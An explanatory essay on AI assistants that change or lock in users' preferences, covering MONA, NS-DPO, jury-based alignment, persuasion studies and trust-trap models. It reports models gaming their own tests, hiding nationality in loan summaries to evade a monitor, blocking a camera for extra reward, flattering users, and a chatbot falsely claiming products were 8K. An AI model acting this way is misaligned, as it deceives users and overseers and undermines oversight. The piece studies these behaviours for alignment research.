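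Some existing systems optimise something close to one of these objectives, often without their designers having chosen it. A recommender that learns to maximise total clicks is close to current-preference scoring, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Developers commonly train chatbots on people's comparisons of finished answers. Carroll and colleagues liken this to final-preference scoring, because people judge an answer after it has affected them, or to the myopic objective if a whole answer counts as one step. These analogies rest on strong assumptions, such as that the system can tell a person's state of mind.

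### Policies that every version of a person would accept

ParetoUD takes the second half of its name from unambiguous desirability. A policy $\pi$ is unambiguously desirable if

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\left[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\right] \quad \text{for every reachable } \theta.$$

This resembles the unanimity condition, but it applies to one person's possible selves instead of the members of a group, and to whole policies instead of single decisions. It doesn't require comparing one self's scale with another's, so the planner could no longer benefit from the 20-point shift in the earlier table.

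In the three-user example, suppose the users keep getting x if the assistant does nothing. Each use of y loses 3 points by profile A, so any plan that includes y even once fails the test, however good it is by profile B. The only policy that passes is to always choose x, which loses the 78 points that planning had gained.

An action can pass the test when every self agrees that the current situation is bad. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook would prefer a push toward cooking and the future teacher a push toward teaching, but all of Taylor's possible selves agree that staying stuck is the worst outcome. Both pushes therefore pass, and the test doesn't determine which one is better.

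Such agreement is rare when a system can change people in many ways, because any set of preferences it could produce is enough to rule out an option, even a set that only its worst behaviour would create. If an assistant plans dinner for a household of six and could give each person any of three sets of tastes, a plan fails if the default is better according to any of those 18 sets. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when only inaction passes this test, designers should ask whether to build the system at all. That question is sensible for a system that could turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but it seems excessive for one that plans dinners.

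The test's result also depends heavily on the default. If doing nothing meant no dinner for the three users, which is worth nothing to any of them, both x and y would pass. The test would then not settle the choice between x and y, on which the two profiles differ. An assistant that already plans every meal has no obvious "do nothing" option to serve as the default.

The test can also approve influence that looks harmful. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day but drinks only one, because he always drinks one less than he aims for. A system could make him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three and drinks two. By his original preferences, this is an improvement from −1 to 0. By his new preferences, he rates his situation at −5, because he is anxious and still missing his target. The plan passes because drinking two units is better than drinking one by every reachable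 set of preferences. Adoption in Pettigrew's unhappy case would pass for the same reason.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, respond that influence on preferences is natural and unavoidable, and that a test which usually recommends inaction makes the problem trivial. They would instead let a system maximise its best estimate of a person's well-being, within limits on how it may change her. One limit concerns conflict between her short-term wants, her goals, her sense of who she is and her values. If $D(\theta_t,s_t)$ measures this conflict at step $t$, the system must keep

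$$\sum_t \gamma^t D(\theta_t,s_t) \le \varepsilon.$$

Another limits how dissatisfied she may be with the whole course of events, judged by the preferences she ends up with.

This would allow an assistant to introduce a household to Thai food. But a system that can shape people's final preferences can satisfy the second limit by making them content with whatever it did, so the proposal relies heavily on its separate limits on manipulation. Someone also has to set the tolerance $\varepsilon$. Kanwal and Tran sketch the proposal but have not tested it on people or in simulation. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, extend their approach to whole populations and warn that AI agents may gain from making people's preferences more predictable, as well as easier to satisfy.

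### Planning one step at a time with an overseer's approval

A planner normally gets its foresight by learning which actions lead to high scores later, and this is also how it discovers that changing people pays. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose getting the foresight from somewhere else. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The system maximises only the current step's reward, but part of that reward is an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later:

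$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a \left[ r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a) \right],$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The approval takes the place of the second term in Bellman's equation. In the three-user example, the system would choose y only if the overseer gave it over 3 points more approval than x. It could not learn by trial and error that moving users to profile B brings higher scores.

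Farquhar and colleagues prove a formal version of this. A system has a control incentive over something if it could score higher by setting that thing directly. An ordinary planner has such an incentive over all later states and rewards, while a system trained with MONA has none over anything after the current step. It still has an incentive to win the overseer's approval, for example by making a bad plan look good.

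The researchers tested MONA in three settings where an early action can make later evaluation easier to satisfy, much as a recommender can make its users easier to please. In the first, a Google language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code, which the researchers graded with those tests. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, so its code scored well on them but did badly on better, hidden tests. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code.

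In the second, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made its decision from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more sceptically when the applicant was English instead of Welsh, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality missed this. With MONA, nationality had no effect on the model's decisions, and the model scored about as well as is possible without that information.

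The third was a simple grid world in which a system had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Systems with long horizons learned to block the camera and push in two boxes for double the reward. The one-step system with good approval pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers added errors to the approval, the system needed a somewhat longer horizon to do the task well, but at some horizons it still did so without cheating.

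None of these experiments involved people whose preferences changed, so applying the results to users' tastes is an extrapolation. But the loan task shows one way the protection could fail with such users. When the researchers based approval on results, by letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task and scoring its decision, the model went back to hiding nationality in its summaries. Similarly, an overseer who approved of recommendations because earlier users had ended up more satisfied would probably bring back the reward for changing users. To avoid this, the overseer has to base approval on whether the plan looks good in advance.

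Using MONA means giving up good plans that the overseer can't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a famous move by AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016. Experts thought the move was a blunder until after the game, and MONA would be unlikely to discover one like it. MONA also doesn't prevent faults that take only one step, such as telling users what they want to hear. Because MONA could reduce performance, Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, but proposed it for much more capable ones.

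A household assistant's overseer might be the household, which would approve a plan for the coming months before it starts. The three users could then decide whether a few weeks of y were worth it. However, they would decide based on the preferences in profile A, and the assistant could still gain by describing profile B too favourably.

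## Keeping an assistant up to date as users' values shift

If an assistant can't influence its users and always knows what they currently want, giving them that at each step is also best over time. But it is hard to know what users want now, because assistants learn from feedback that people gave in the past, sometimes years ago.

### How stored comparisons become a fixed policy

To teach a language model what people want, developers usually show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The standard model of these choices, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each answer $a$ to a prompt $x$ a reward $r(x,a)$. It assumes that people prefer $a$ to $a'$ with probability

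$$P(a \succ a') = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,a')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Developers can fit a separate reward model to the comparisons and then train the assistant to score well on it. They can also use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and adjusts the assistant directly to make the preferred answers more likely.

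The reward in this formula does not depend on time. Suppose that all users once preferred formal replies and now all prefer chatty ones, but 80% of the stored comparisons come from before the change. The fitted model then gives the formal reply an 80% chance of being preferred, although every current user prefers the chatty one. The assistant's policy is fixed after training and reflects this mixture of old and current preferences, so the error persists until someone retrains the assistant.

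Many developers refresh their data. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) describes training methods that repeatedly update the reward model. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) suggests that feedback from present-day annotators may be one reason language models reflect recent opinions.

A model can reflect recent opinion without tracking how opinion has changed. In *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) asked six language models to predict how people in 72 countries had answered survey questions in an earlier and a later year. Where attitudes had clearly shifted, a model's predictions for the two years were both closer to the real answers from one year than to those from the other in 80% to 87% of cases, depending on the model. Stating the year in the prompt helped little overall.

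Outdated information about users' values does less harm if the assistant only needs to pick the most popular option. Saha and colleagues found that the most common answer stayed the same in 68% of the cases where attitudes had shifted.

### The trade-off between lag and noise

An assistant that keeps collecting feedback must decide how much weight to give the latest answers. Suppose it wants to know how much more welfare a household gets from y than from x. The true difference rises by $v$ per step, and at each step the assistant gets one reading of it, with a random error of standard deviation $s$. It updates its estimate by the rule

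$$\text{new estimate} = (1-k) \times \text{old estimate} + k \times \text{latest reading}.$$

Averaging makes the estimate lag behind the truth. Each reading closes a share $k$ of the gap, and the gap then widens by $v$ before the next decision. It settles where these two amounts are equal, at $v/k$. The random errors also leave some noise in the estimate. A reading that is $j$ steps old has weight $k(1-k)^j$, so the variance from all past errors is

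$$k^2 s^2 \sum_{j=0}^{\infty} (1-k)^{2j} = \frac{k s^2}{2-k}.$$

Adding the squared lag gives the expected squared error:

$$\left(\frac{v}{k}\right)^2 + \frac{k s^2}{2-k}.$$

With $v = 0.01$ and $s = 1$, different weights give these errors:

| Weight $k$ | Squared error from lag | Squared error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.000 | 0.005 | 1.005 |
| 0.03 | 0.111 | 0.015 | 0.126 |
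| 0.07 | 0.020 | 0.036 | 0.057 |
| 0.2 | 0.003 | 0.111 | 0.114 |
| 1 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

An assistant that trusts only the latest reading does about as badly as one that gives each new reading a weight of 1%. When $k$ is small, the noise term is close to $ks^2/2$, and the total is smallest near

$$k = \left(\frac{4v^2}{s^2}\right)^{1/3},$$

which is about 0.07 here. Because of the cube root, the best weight changes slowly. If tastes drifted eight times as fast, it would only quadruple.

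At $k = 0.07$, ignoring noise, the assistant switches to y about 14 steps after y overtakes x. This delay reduces total welfare by only about 1 unit, because the two options are almost equally good around that time. The loss is larger if y suddenly goes from being worth 1 less than x to 1 more. The assistant then keeps choosing x for ten steps and loses 1 unit at each, or 10 in total.

Pooling people's answers reduces the noise. If the values of 100 users drift together and the assistant averages their answers, $s$ falls to 0.1, the best weight rises to about 0.3, and the squared error drops from 0.057 to about 0.003. But the assistant then tracks only the average, and would miss a user whose values are moving the other way.

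*Stochastic Optimization under Distributional Drift* (Cutler, Drusvyatskiy and Harchaoui, 2021) derives the same cube-root rule for a much wider class of learning problems, with the learner's step size in place of $k$. It also shows that when drift is slow compared with noise, a learner reaches the lowest achievable error sooner if it starts with large steps and shrinks them in stages. By the same logic, a household assistant should adjust quickly in its first weeks and more slowly later.

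### Giving recent comparisons more weight

Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) apply this kind of weighting to language models in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. Their method, non-stationary direct preference optimisation (NS-DPO), attaches a date to every comparison and lets rewards change over time, so that at date $t$ people prefer $a$ to $a'$ with probability $\sigma\big(r(x,a,t) - r(x,a',t)\big)$. It aims to fit the reward at the current date $T$.

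Let $\pi(a|x)$ be the probability that the assistant gives answer $a$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|x)$ the same probability before this training. For comparison $i$, in which someone preferred $a_i$ to $a_i'$, DPO measures how far training has moved the assistant towards the preferred answer:

$$h_i = \tau \log \frac{\pi(a_i|x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i|x_i)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(a_i'|x_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_i'|x_i)}.$$

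The number $\tau$ controls how closely the assistant stays to its original behaviour. Ordinary DPO minimises the sum of $-\log \sigma(h_i)$ over all comparisons. NS-DPO multiplies each term by a weight that shrinks with the comparison's age:

$$\sum_i \gamma_p^{\,T-t_i-1}\,\big(-\log \sigma(h_i)\big).$$

Here $\gamma_p$ discounts the past, as in Kumar and Yeoh's records of fairness, and corresponds to $1-k$. When $\gamma_p$ is 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 steps. In the example of formal and chatty replies, suppose the comparisons are spread evenly over 100 steps and users changed their minds after step 80. The comparisons made after the change then carry 65% of the weight, so the chatty reply ranks higher.

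Son and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a simplified class of assistants. They assume nothing about the drift except that its total size is at most $B$. With $n$ comparisons spread over time, the expected shortfall from the best current policy is at most proportional to $\sqrt{B}/n^{1/4}$, ignoring logarithmic factors and the number of features. When preferences don't drift, standard methods achieve $1/\sqrt{n}$. Halving the bound for a fixed $B$ therefore takes 16 times as much data, compared with four times when there is no drift. If users keep drifting at a steady rate, $B$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the bound gets worse over time.

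The tests of NS-DPO used a version of Llama 2, a language model from 2023, and artificial preference drift. In one test, the training preferences shifted gradually from American survey opinions to those of Germany, Japan or Brazil. NS-DPO predicted the final country's preferences with over 60% accuracy, compared with about 55% for standard methods. Putting the date in the prompt made no real difference, much as in *ChronoCulture*.

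In another test, one automated judge supplied the preferences up to a certain step and another supplied the rest. NS-DPO's advantage reached about 20 percentage points when the switch came late and reversed most of the preferences. Without drift, it matched ordinary DPO. That makes it useful for developers who don't know whether preferences have changed, but real users' preferences may change in less orderly ways than those in these datasets.

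The finished assistant still follows a fixed policy, although one based on more recent preferences. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proposes inferring people's current rewards from a few recent examples, without retraining. It argues that the time people take to respond helps identify those rewards. This approach would still have to overcome the bias towards outdated preferences that Li and colleagues found.

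### Updating a jury instead of the whole model

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) separates the resource-intensive part of learning people's values from the part that needs frequent updates. Developers first use comparisons from many people to learn a small set of basic reward functions, $V$. Each person $n$ has a reward model, $R_n = w_n V$, where $w_n$ weights each basic function by how much that person cares about it.

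For each question, a language model proposes several candidate answers, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. To update the system, developers ask new people a small selection of the original questions and fit only these people's weights, leaving $V$ unchanged. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons per person were enough.

The proof of concept used simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The basic functions were six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman set the weights by hand, so that most people in the 16th-century group valued authority and purity highly, while most in the 21st-century group valued care and equality. The fitted reward models ranked pairs of answers in the same order as the true ones 86% to 91% of the time.

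Juries of 30 then chose answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft under four voting rules. The choice of rule matters more when old jurors stay in the pool. All four rules gave the same answer in seven of nine cases when the jurors came from one century, but on only one question of three when they came equally from all three centuries. On gender equality, plurality and instant-runoff voting usually produced the 16th-century jury's answer, while the Borda count and Copeland's method, which counts wins in pairwise majority votes, usually produced the 20th-century jury's.

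To limit their influence, Freedman proposes a sliding window that keeps only jurors recruited in the last $\omega$ steps. The error is the average distance that people's weights would have to move to turn the jury's distribution of values into the population's. If the population moves by at most $\delta$ per step, then

$$\text{error} \le \text{estimation error} + \text{sampling error} + \frac{(\omega-1)\,\delta}{2}.$$

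The last term is lag. A longer window increases lag but supplies more jurors, which reduces the sampling error. The sampling error falls slowly because the jury has to represent the whole spread of values, not just the average. With six basic functions, halving the bound on this error takes roughly 32 times as many jurors.

The formula covers only values that the fixed basic functions can express, so new weights could not capture a new concern that $V$ left out. The experiment could not reveal this problem because the same six concerns generated both the simulated preferences and the reward models. The jury also depends on the language model to propose an answer that people would now want.

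### Telling a change of mind from an inconsistent answer

All these methods need a rough estimate of how much of the variation in people's answers is real change. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) studied this by asking people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. They analysed answers from 404 participants who completed three to five sessions within two weeks. Each session contained 60 comparisons of patients who differed in features such as time on the waiting list, number of dependants and expected years of life gained. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session.

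When participants saw the same comparison repeatedly, they departed from their usual answer about 6% to 20% of the time on average, and more often when the choice involved many trade-offs. When a separate model was fitted to each person's answers in each session, models from sessions further apart agreed less, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

Some participants came to rely on fewer features. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have been tired and taken a short cut. Keswani and colleagues point out that an assistant should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second, but that choices alone don't show which has occurred. Other participants kept changing how much importance they gave each feature. For the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both relatively unstable, one type of personal model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than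 for the most stable group. In three of four tests, its errors for these people also increased with the number of questions since training.

Repeating questions at different intervals can help distinguish drifting values from random errors. Suppose someone's values are fixed but she gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, independently on each occasion. Two of her answers to the same question will differ 18% of the time, whether they are an hour or a year apart. If her values are drifting, disagreement should grow with the interval. Two weeks is a short period for detecting that, and fatigue can also build up over several sessions.

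People can also change their standards without changing which option they prefer. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed language models. They included only models that had not changed. From May 2023 to August 2024, the share of votes rating both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month for the same pair of models. It also rose among votes from the same internet address, which suggests that individual voters became harsher. Yet in 2024, when voters picked a winner, they chose the stronger model about as often as before.

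This resembles subtracting a constant from all of Ben's utilities, which doesn't affect the choice of a single dinner. An assistant that learns from comparisons could ignore the change, while one trained on labels such as "acceptable" would mix different standards. Chen and colleagues show that models that haven't changed can serve as a reference. Subtracting the monthly trend in votes on other models reduced the average rise for a given model from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. They recommend reporting both the adjusted and the current ratings, because users' needs may really have grown.

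### Whether an assistant should follow every change

For an assistant, doing "what people want" can mean following what they wanted when developers trained it (static alignment) or what they want now (dynamic alignment).

The main argument for following present wishes is that people should not have to live by values they have abandoned. Freedman imagines that the researchers at the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, which helped found the field of AI, had built a system with their own values, and that people used it as widely as they now use language models. Its values would seem repressive today, and relying on it would have discouraged people from developing better ones. A static assistant also preserves its designers' mistakes, while a dynamic one can treat a correction as information about what people want.

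Values may not improve steadily, and this argument doesn't require them to. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026) notes that several former Soviet states moved back towards traditional values after the economic collapse of the early 1990s. A dynamic assistant would follow such a reversal whether or not people later regretted it. The assistant would also be easier to manipulate, because anyone who could distort the feedback could change its behaviour. Tracking people closely also requires a lot of information about them. Collecting less protects their privacy but makes the estimates noisier, so the assistant has to adapt more slowly.

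*Beyond Static Models* (2026), a survey of how language models keep learning, argues that updating values differs from updating facts because old and new values can conflict. Someone has to decide which values to keep, which to replace and which to apply only in some contexts. One open question is whether general safety rules should override local changes in preference.

An assistant should also sometimes follow a single user's earlier wish over her later ones, as with the smoker who wanted help to stop. Suppose a user asks her assistant to block shopping sites after ten at night, and then asks it at midnight to unblock them. Giving new requests a low weight would only delay the problem, because after enough midnight requests the average would shift and the assistant would conclude that she had changed her mind. It should instead ask her whether she still wants the rule, at a time of day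 when she isn't trying to shop. If she then wants to drop it, her earlier wish gives the assistant little reason to refuse.

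## When the assistant itself moves the values it follows

The user who wants shopping sites blocked at night decided on that rule herself. But an assistant that talks to her every day may also change what she wants. If it does, the assistant will be adapting partly to changes it caused.

### Training for immediate approval

Developers often train assistants on how people rate a reply when they first read it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that the update's combined changes had weakened the signals that limited flattery.

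This was only loosely a failure of step-wise optimisation, because a thumbs-up is a poor measure of welfare even when welfare is judged by people's present preferences. Someone may enjoy hearing that her business plan is brilliant and still prefer, at that moment, to know what is wrong with it. The episode also doesn't show that flattery changed anyone's values, since OpenAI's account is about how the model behaved and how people rated it.

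Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied immediate feedback in a setting where they could calculate users' true utility. A chatbot advises a customer who needs, for example, a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the features and prices of three products, but the customer has to ask about them. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying an unsuitable product scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid. During training, another language model simulated the customer and rated the chatbot right after each conversation. Satisfaction rose as training continued, while true utility fell below zero. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two of the televisions had 8K resolution when none of the three did.

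Their remedy is to simulate what happens after the purchase and show the result to the rater first. They then compared the two kinds of chatbot in a study with 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating once the outcome was known | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
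| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were nearly the same, although one chatbot left people worse off than if they had bought nothing. A rating given before the television arrives is partly a prediction, so the chatbot could raise it by making the buyer more optimistic.

However, the researchers assigned each participant a requirement, which stayed the same throughout. Their results show that immediate approval can mislead even when preferences are fixed, but not what happens when preferences change. If a chatbot could persuade customers that they had never needed 8K, ratings in hindsight would reward it for that, as final-preference scoring does. Farquhar and colleagues tried to avoid this danger by having an overseer approve plans in advance. Waiting for the outcome before collecting ratings protects users from false promises, but it also gives the assistant more time to change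 the preferences of the person who will judge it.

### How far assistants change people's views

AI models can change people's opinions in experiments. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had people in Britain rate their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation. AI models moved them about 14 points further than a chat on a neutral topic did. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved them about 8 points further than the neutral chat, although the debaters had picked the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing.

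The models' advantage seems to come from how much information they supply. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. A model limited to human message lengths and typing speeds made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had practised against it.

Most of the effect faded, falling from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again five to ten months later. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month. At that rate of decay, almost nothing would remain after ten months, yet 1.9 points is about 15% of the original effect. The two studies aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a small part of the change lasts much longer than the rest.

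This matters when a planner could gain by changing its users' tastes. In the three-user example, a single choice of y changed people's tastes permanently. If tastes drifted back, the planner would have to keep choosing y to maintain the change, which would make influence less rewarding. But an assistant that people use every day has many chances to renew its influence.

Repeated covert persuasion had little effect in the longest experiment of this kind. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same but then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by the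 equivalent of 1 percentage point, while the single open conversation moved it by 21.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot can't force anyone to sit through an argument. Their conclusion may depend on the subject, though. Any single economic policy probably comes up rarely when people use a chatbot for work or recipes, but a household assistant deals with dinner every week.

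Other evidence points to limited influence in ordinary use. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shifted people's views when told to argue for a side but had no detectable effect without that instruction. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the persuasive power measured in studies has not shown up in the real world.

All of these studies measured opinions on particular questions, or single decisions such as a donation. Values like security and achievement are more general and tend to last longer. Kanwal and Tran cite the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, who argued that the conditions people grow up in shape their core values, so a society's values change as new generations replace older ones. Eight weeks is far too short to detect such change. A proper test would give personal assistants to some people but not others,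 and compare how the two groups' values develop over many years.

The experiments also focused on assistants that argue for a position. An assistant might instead slow changes in people's outlook by agreeing with them and repeating back the views they held last year.

### A model in which users and assistants follow each other

Tomašev and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, model this quieter influence in a population where everyone has a personal assistant. A list of numbers $V$ describes a user's values, and another list $M$ describes the assistant's picture of them. The assistant updates its picture by the same kind of averaging as before, with $\lambda$ as the weight on the latest observation:

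$$M_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)M_t + \lambda V_t.$$

The user's values change too:

$$V_{t+1} = V_t + \alpha(M_t - V_t) + w(E_t - V_t) + w_{\text{soc}}(\bar V_t - V_t) + \text{noise}.$$

The first pull, with strength $\alpha$, is towards the assistant's picture of her. The second is towards $E$, the values that work best in her present environment, and $w$ measures how fast she learns from experience. The third is towards $\bar V$, the average of the values of the people she knows. The noise represents her own experiments. Tomašev and colleagues call $\alpha$ "alignment strength" because they think people trust a closely aligned assistant more and so let it influence them more. In the equations, $\alpha$ only sets how strongly the assistant influences her.

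To see the effect of the assistant alone, leave out the other people and the noise, and let the environment move at a constant speed $v$. Eventually the user and the picture move at that speed as well. The picture moves by $\lambda(V-M)$ per step, so

$$\lambda(V-M) = v, \qquad V - M = \frac{v}{\lambda}.$$

The user moves by $w(E-V) - \alpha(V-M)$ per step. Setting this equal to $v$ and substituting for $V-M$ gives her distance behind the environment:

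$$E - V = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

When $v = 0.01$, $w = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the user trails the environment by 0.1 if the assistant has no influence on her. With $\alpha = 0.2$, she trails it by 0.3, and the assistant's estimate of her preferences, which is always a little behind her, trails the environment by 0.4.

The gap between the user and the assistant's picture of her is $v/\lambda = 0.1$ in both cases, so a developer who checked how well the assistant knew her would get the same result whether or not it was holding her back. The user wouldn't notice either. In the model, she relies on the assistant with probability $\exp(-5\,\|V-M\|^2)$ at the default setting, which is 95% here. Her trust depends only on how well the assistant matches her, so it stays high even as both fall behind. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap. In an extended version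 of the model, flattery makes it worse by hiding part of the gap from her.

Faster updating shortens the lag, from 0.3 at $\lambda = 0.1$ to 0.15 at $\lambda = 0.4$. A low weight on new feedback therefore both leaves the assistant's estimates out of date and slows the change in the user's values, so the best weight is higher than in the earlier calculation.

### Whether the lock-in lasts

Tomašev and colleagues also simulated the full model, usually with 1,000 users, 60 dimensions of value and 10,000 steps. By default, $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ were 0.1, $w$ and $w_{\text{soc}}$ were 0.05, and the environment drifted by 0.002 per step in random directions. Each user's utility depended on how closely the environment matched both the user's own values and the values their assistant acted on. Average utility fell as $\alpha$ rose.

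They then moved the environment suddenly by 0.8 and counted the steps until average utility returned to 90% of its earlier level. Recovery took longer with more influence, and much longer when $\alpha$ was above 0.25 and $\lambda$ below 0.1. In a shorter run of 150 steps, they moved the environment by 1.5 at step 30. The population with $\alpha = 0.1$ recovered quickly. In the population with $\alpha = 0.5$, which they describe as trapped, users kept relying heavily on their assistants.

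"Trapped" is too strong a word for what the equations imply. Tomašev and colleagues themselves prove that the effect of any single shock eventually dies away if $\alpha$, $\lambda$ and the other rates are positive. At the default settings, the equations give these recovery times for the average user:

| Influence $\alpha$ | Steps to halve the remaining gap, in the long run | Share of the gap left after 120 steps |
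|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14 | under 1% |
| 0.1 | 31 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 89 | 37% |

The short run ended 120 steps after the shock, when the strongly influenced users would still have been catching up. The model therefore predicts long delays after a shock and a permanent lag under steady drift, but the users eventually catch up if the environment stops changing.

Two extensions have more lasting effects. In the first, the assistant's picture also moves at a rate $c$ towards a fixed set of values $C$ chosen by its developer. The picture then never fully catches up with the user, so it never stops pulling her. If $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda$, $w$ and $c$ are all 0.1, she settles halfway between $C$ and the values that suit her environment, even if nothing is drifting.

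In the second, the environment depends on people's values, as laws and institutions do. If it moves towards the population's average values at a rate $\kappa$, and outside forces push it at speed $v$, its final speed is

$$\frac{v}{1 + \frac{\kappa}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right)}.$$

With $\kappa = w = 0.1$, the environment moves at half of $v$ without the assistants' influence and at a quarter of $v$ with the influence from the earlier example. Users who are slow to change hold back their institutions, which then give users less reason to change. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation. The users' lag behind their institutions grows only from 0.05 to 0.075, so measuring only that lag would greatly understate how much the assistants had slowed the whole society.

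### Whether the environment is right

Calling any of these a loss assumes that the environment determines which values are best. If $E$ is where people ought to be, any delay in getting there is a loss by definition. Tomašev and colleagues admit that this assumption can be wrong. A society might drift towards abandoning human rights, and an assistant that held people near their earlier values would then protect them. The equations are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to tell whether the lag is good or bad.

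Their measure of utility is a form of scoring by privileged preferences. The result changes if the user's own values are the standard instead. In the example with $\lambda = 0.1$, the values that the assistant acts on are at these distances from three possible standards:

| Standard | Without influence | With influence |
|---|---|---|
| The user's current values | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| The values she would have held without the influence | 0.1 | 0.3 |
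| The environment's values | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Judged by the user's current values, the influence does no harm, because she has slowed down along with the assistant and it serves her equally well either way. The influence is harmful under the second standard, which assumes only that her own development, left alone, deserves some respect, not that the environment is right. That seems a safer basis for worrying about lock-in, though it would also count against an assistant that had kept her from drifting into something terrible.

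The same assumption affects the remedy. Tomašev and colleagues propose that $\alpha$ should fall when a user is far from the environment's values and return to normal once she has caught up. In their simulations, lowering $\alpha$ alone left the assistant with an outdated picture of the user, and it pulled her back when its influence returned, so they also raised $\lambda$ during the change. But a real assistant would need to know $E$, or have a substitute for it, to do this. Updating quickly from what the user now says is a cruder remedy, but it doesn't require knowing $E$.

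No one has measured $\alpha$ for real assistants, and the persuasion experiments can't be used to estimate it, because they tested whether a chatbot could move people to a new view, while $\alpha$ describes a pull back towards their own past.

### Making the path of preferences the target

Kanwal and Tran propose Constructive Alignment, in which developers would govern how a person's preferences change over time as well as how well the assistant satisfies them. They separate what an assistant does from how it presents options and asks questions, because people design the presentation and it also influences users.

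Besides the limits on inner conflict and final dissatisfaction described earlier, the proposal sets three others.

**Bounded influence** compares her preferences $\theta_t$ under the assistant's policy $\pi$ with those under a baseline policy $\pi_0$. If $d$ measures the distance between two sets of preferences, the influence at step $t$ is

$$\Delta_t = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big),$$

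and the policy must keep $\sum_t \Delta_t \le B$ and every $\Delta_t \le \delta_{\max}$. In the example from the population model, the assistant holds the user 0.2 behind where she would otherwise be. That uses up 0.2 of the budget at every step, so a budget of 20 lasts about 100 steps. Kanwal and Tran intend $\delta_{\max}$ to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits how far apart the two paths may be at any moment.

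The formula can also miss influence because it compares averages. Suppose an assistant is equally likely to push a user strongly to the left or strongly to the right, and she would otherwise end up in the middle. Her expected position matches the baseline, so the measured influence is zero. Comparing the full range of possible outcomes would correct this.

How far someone's values move doesn't show whether the change was legitimate. An honest argument and a lie may each turn a person vegetarian, moving their values equally far. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which avoids that process by deceiving them.

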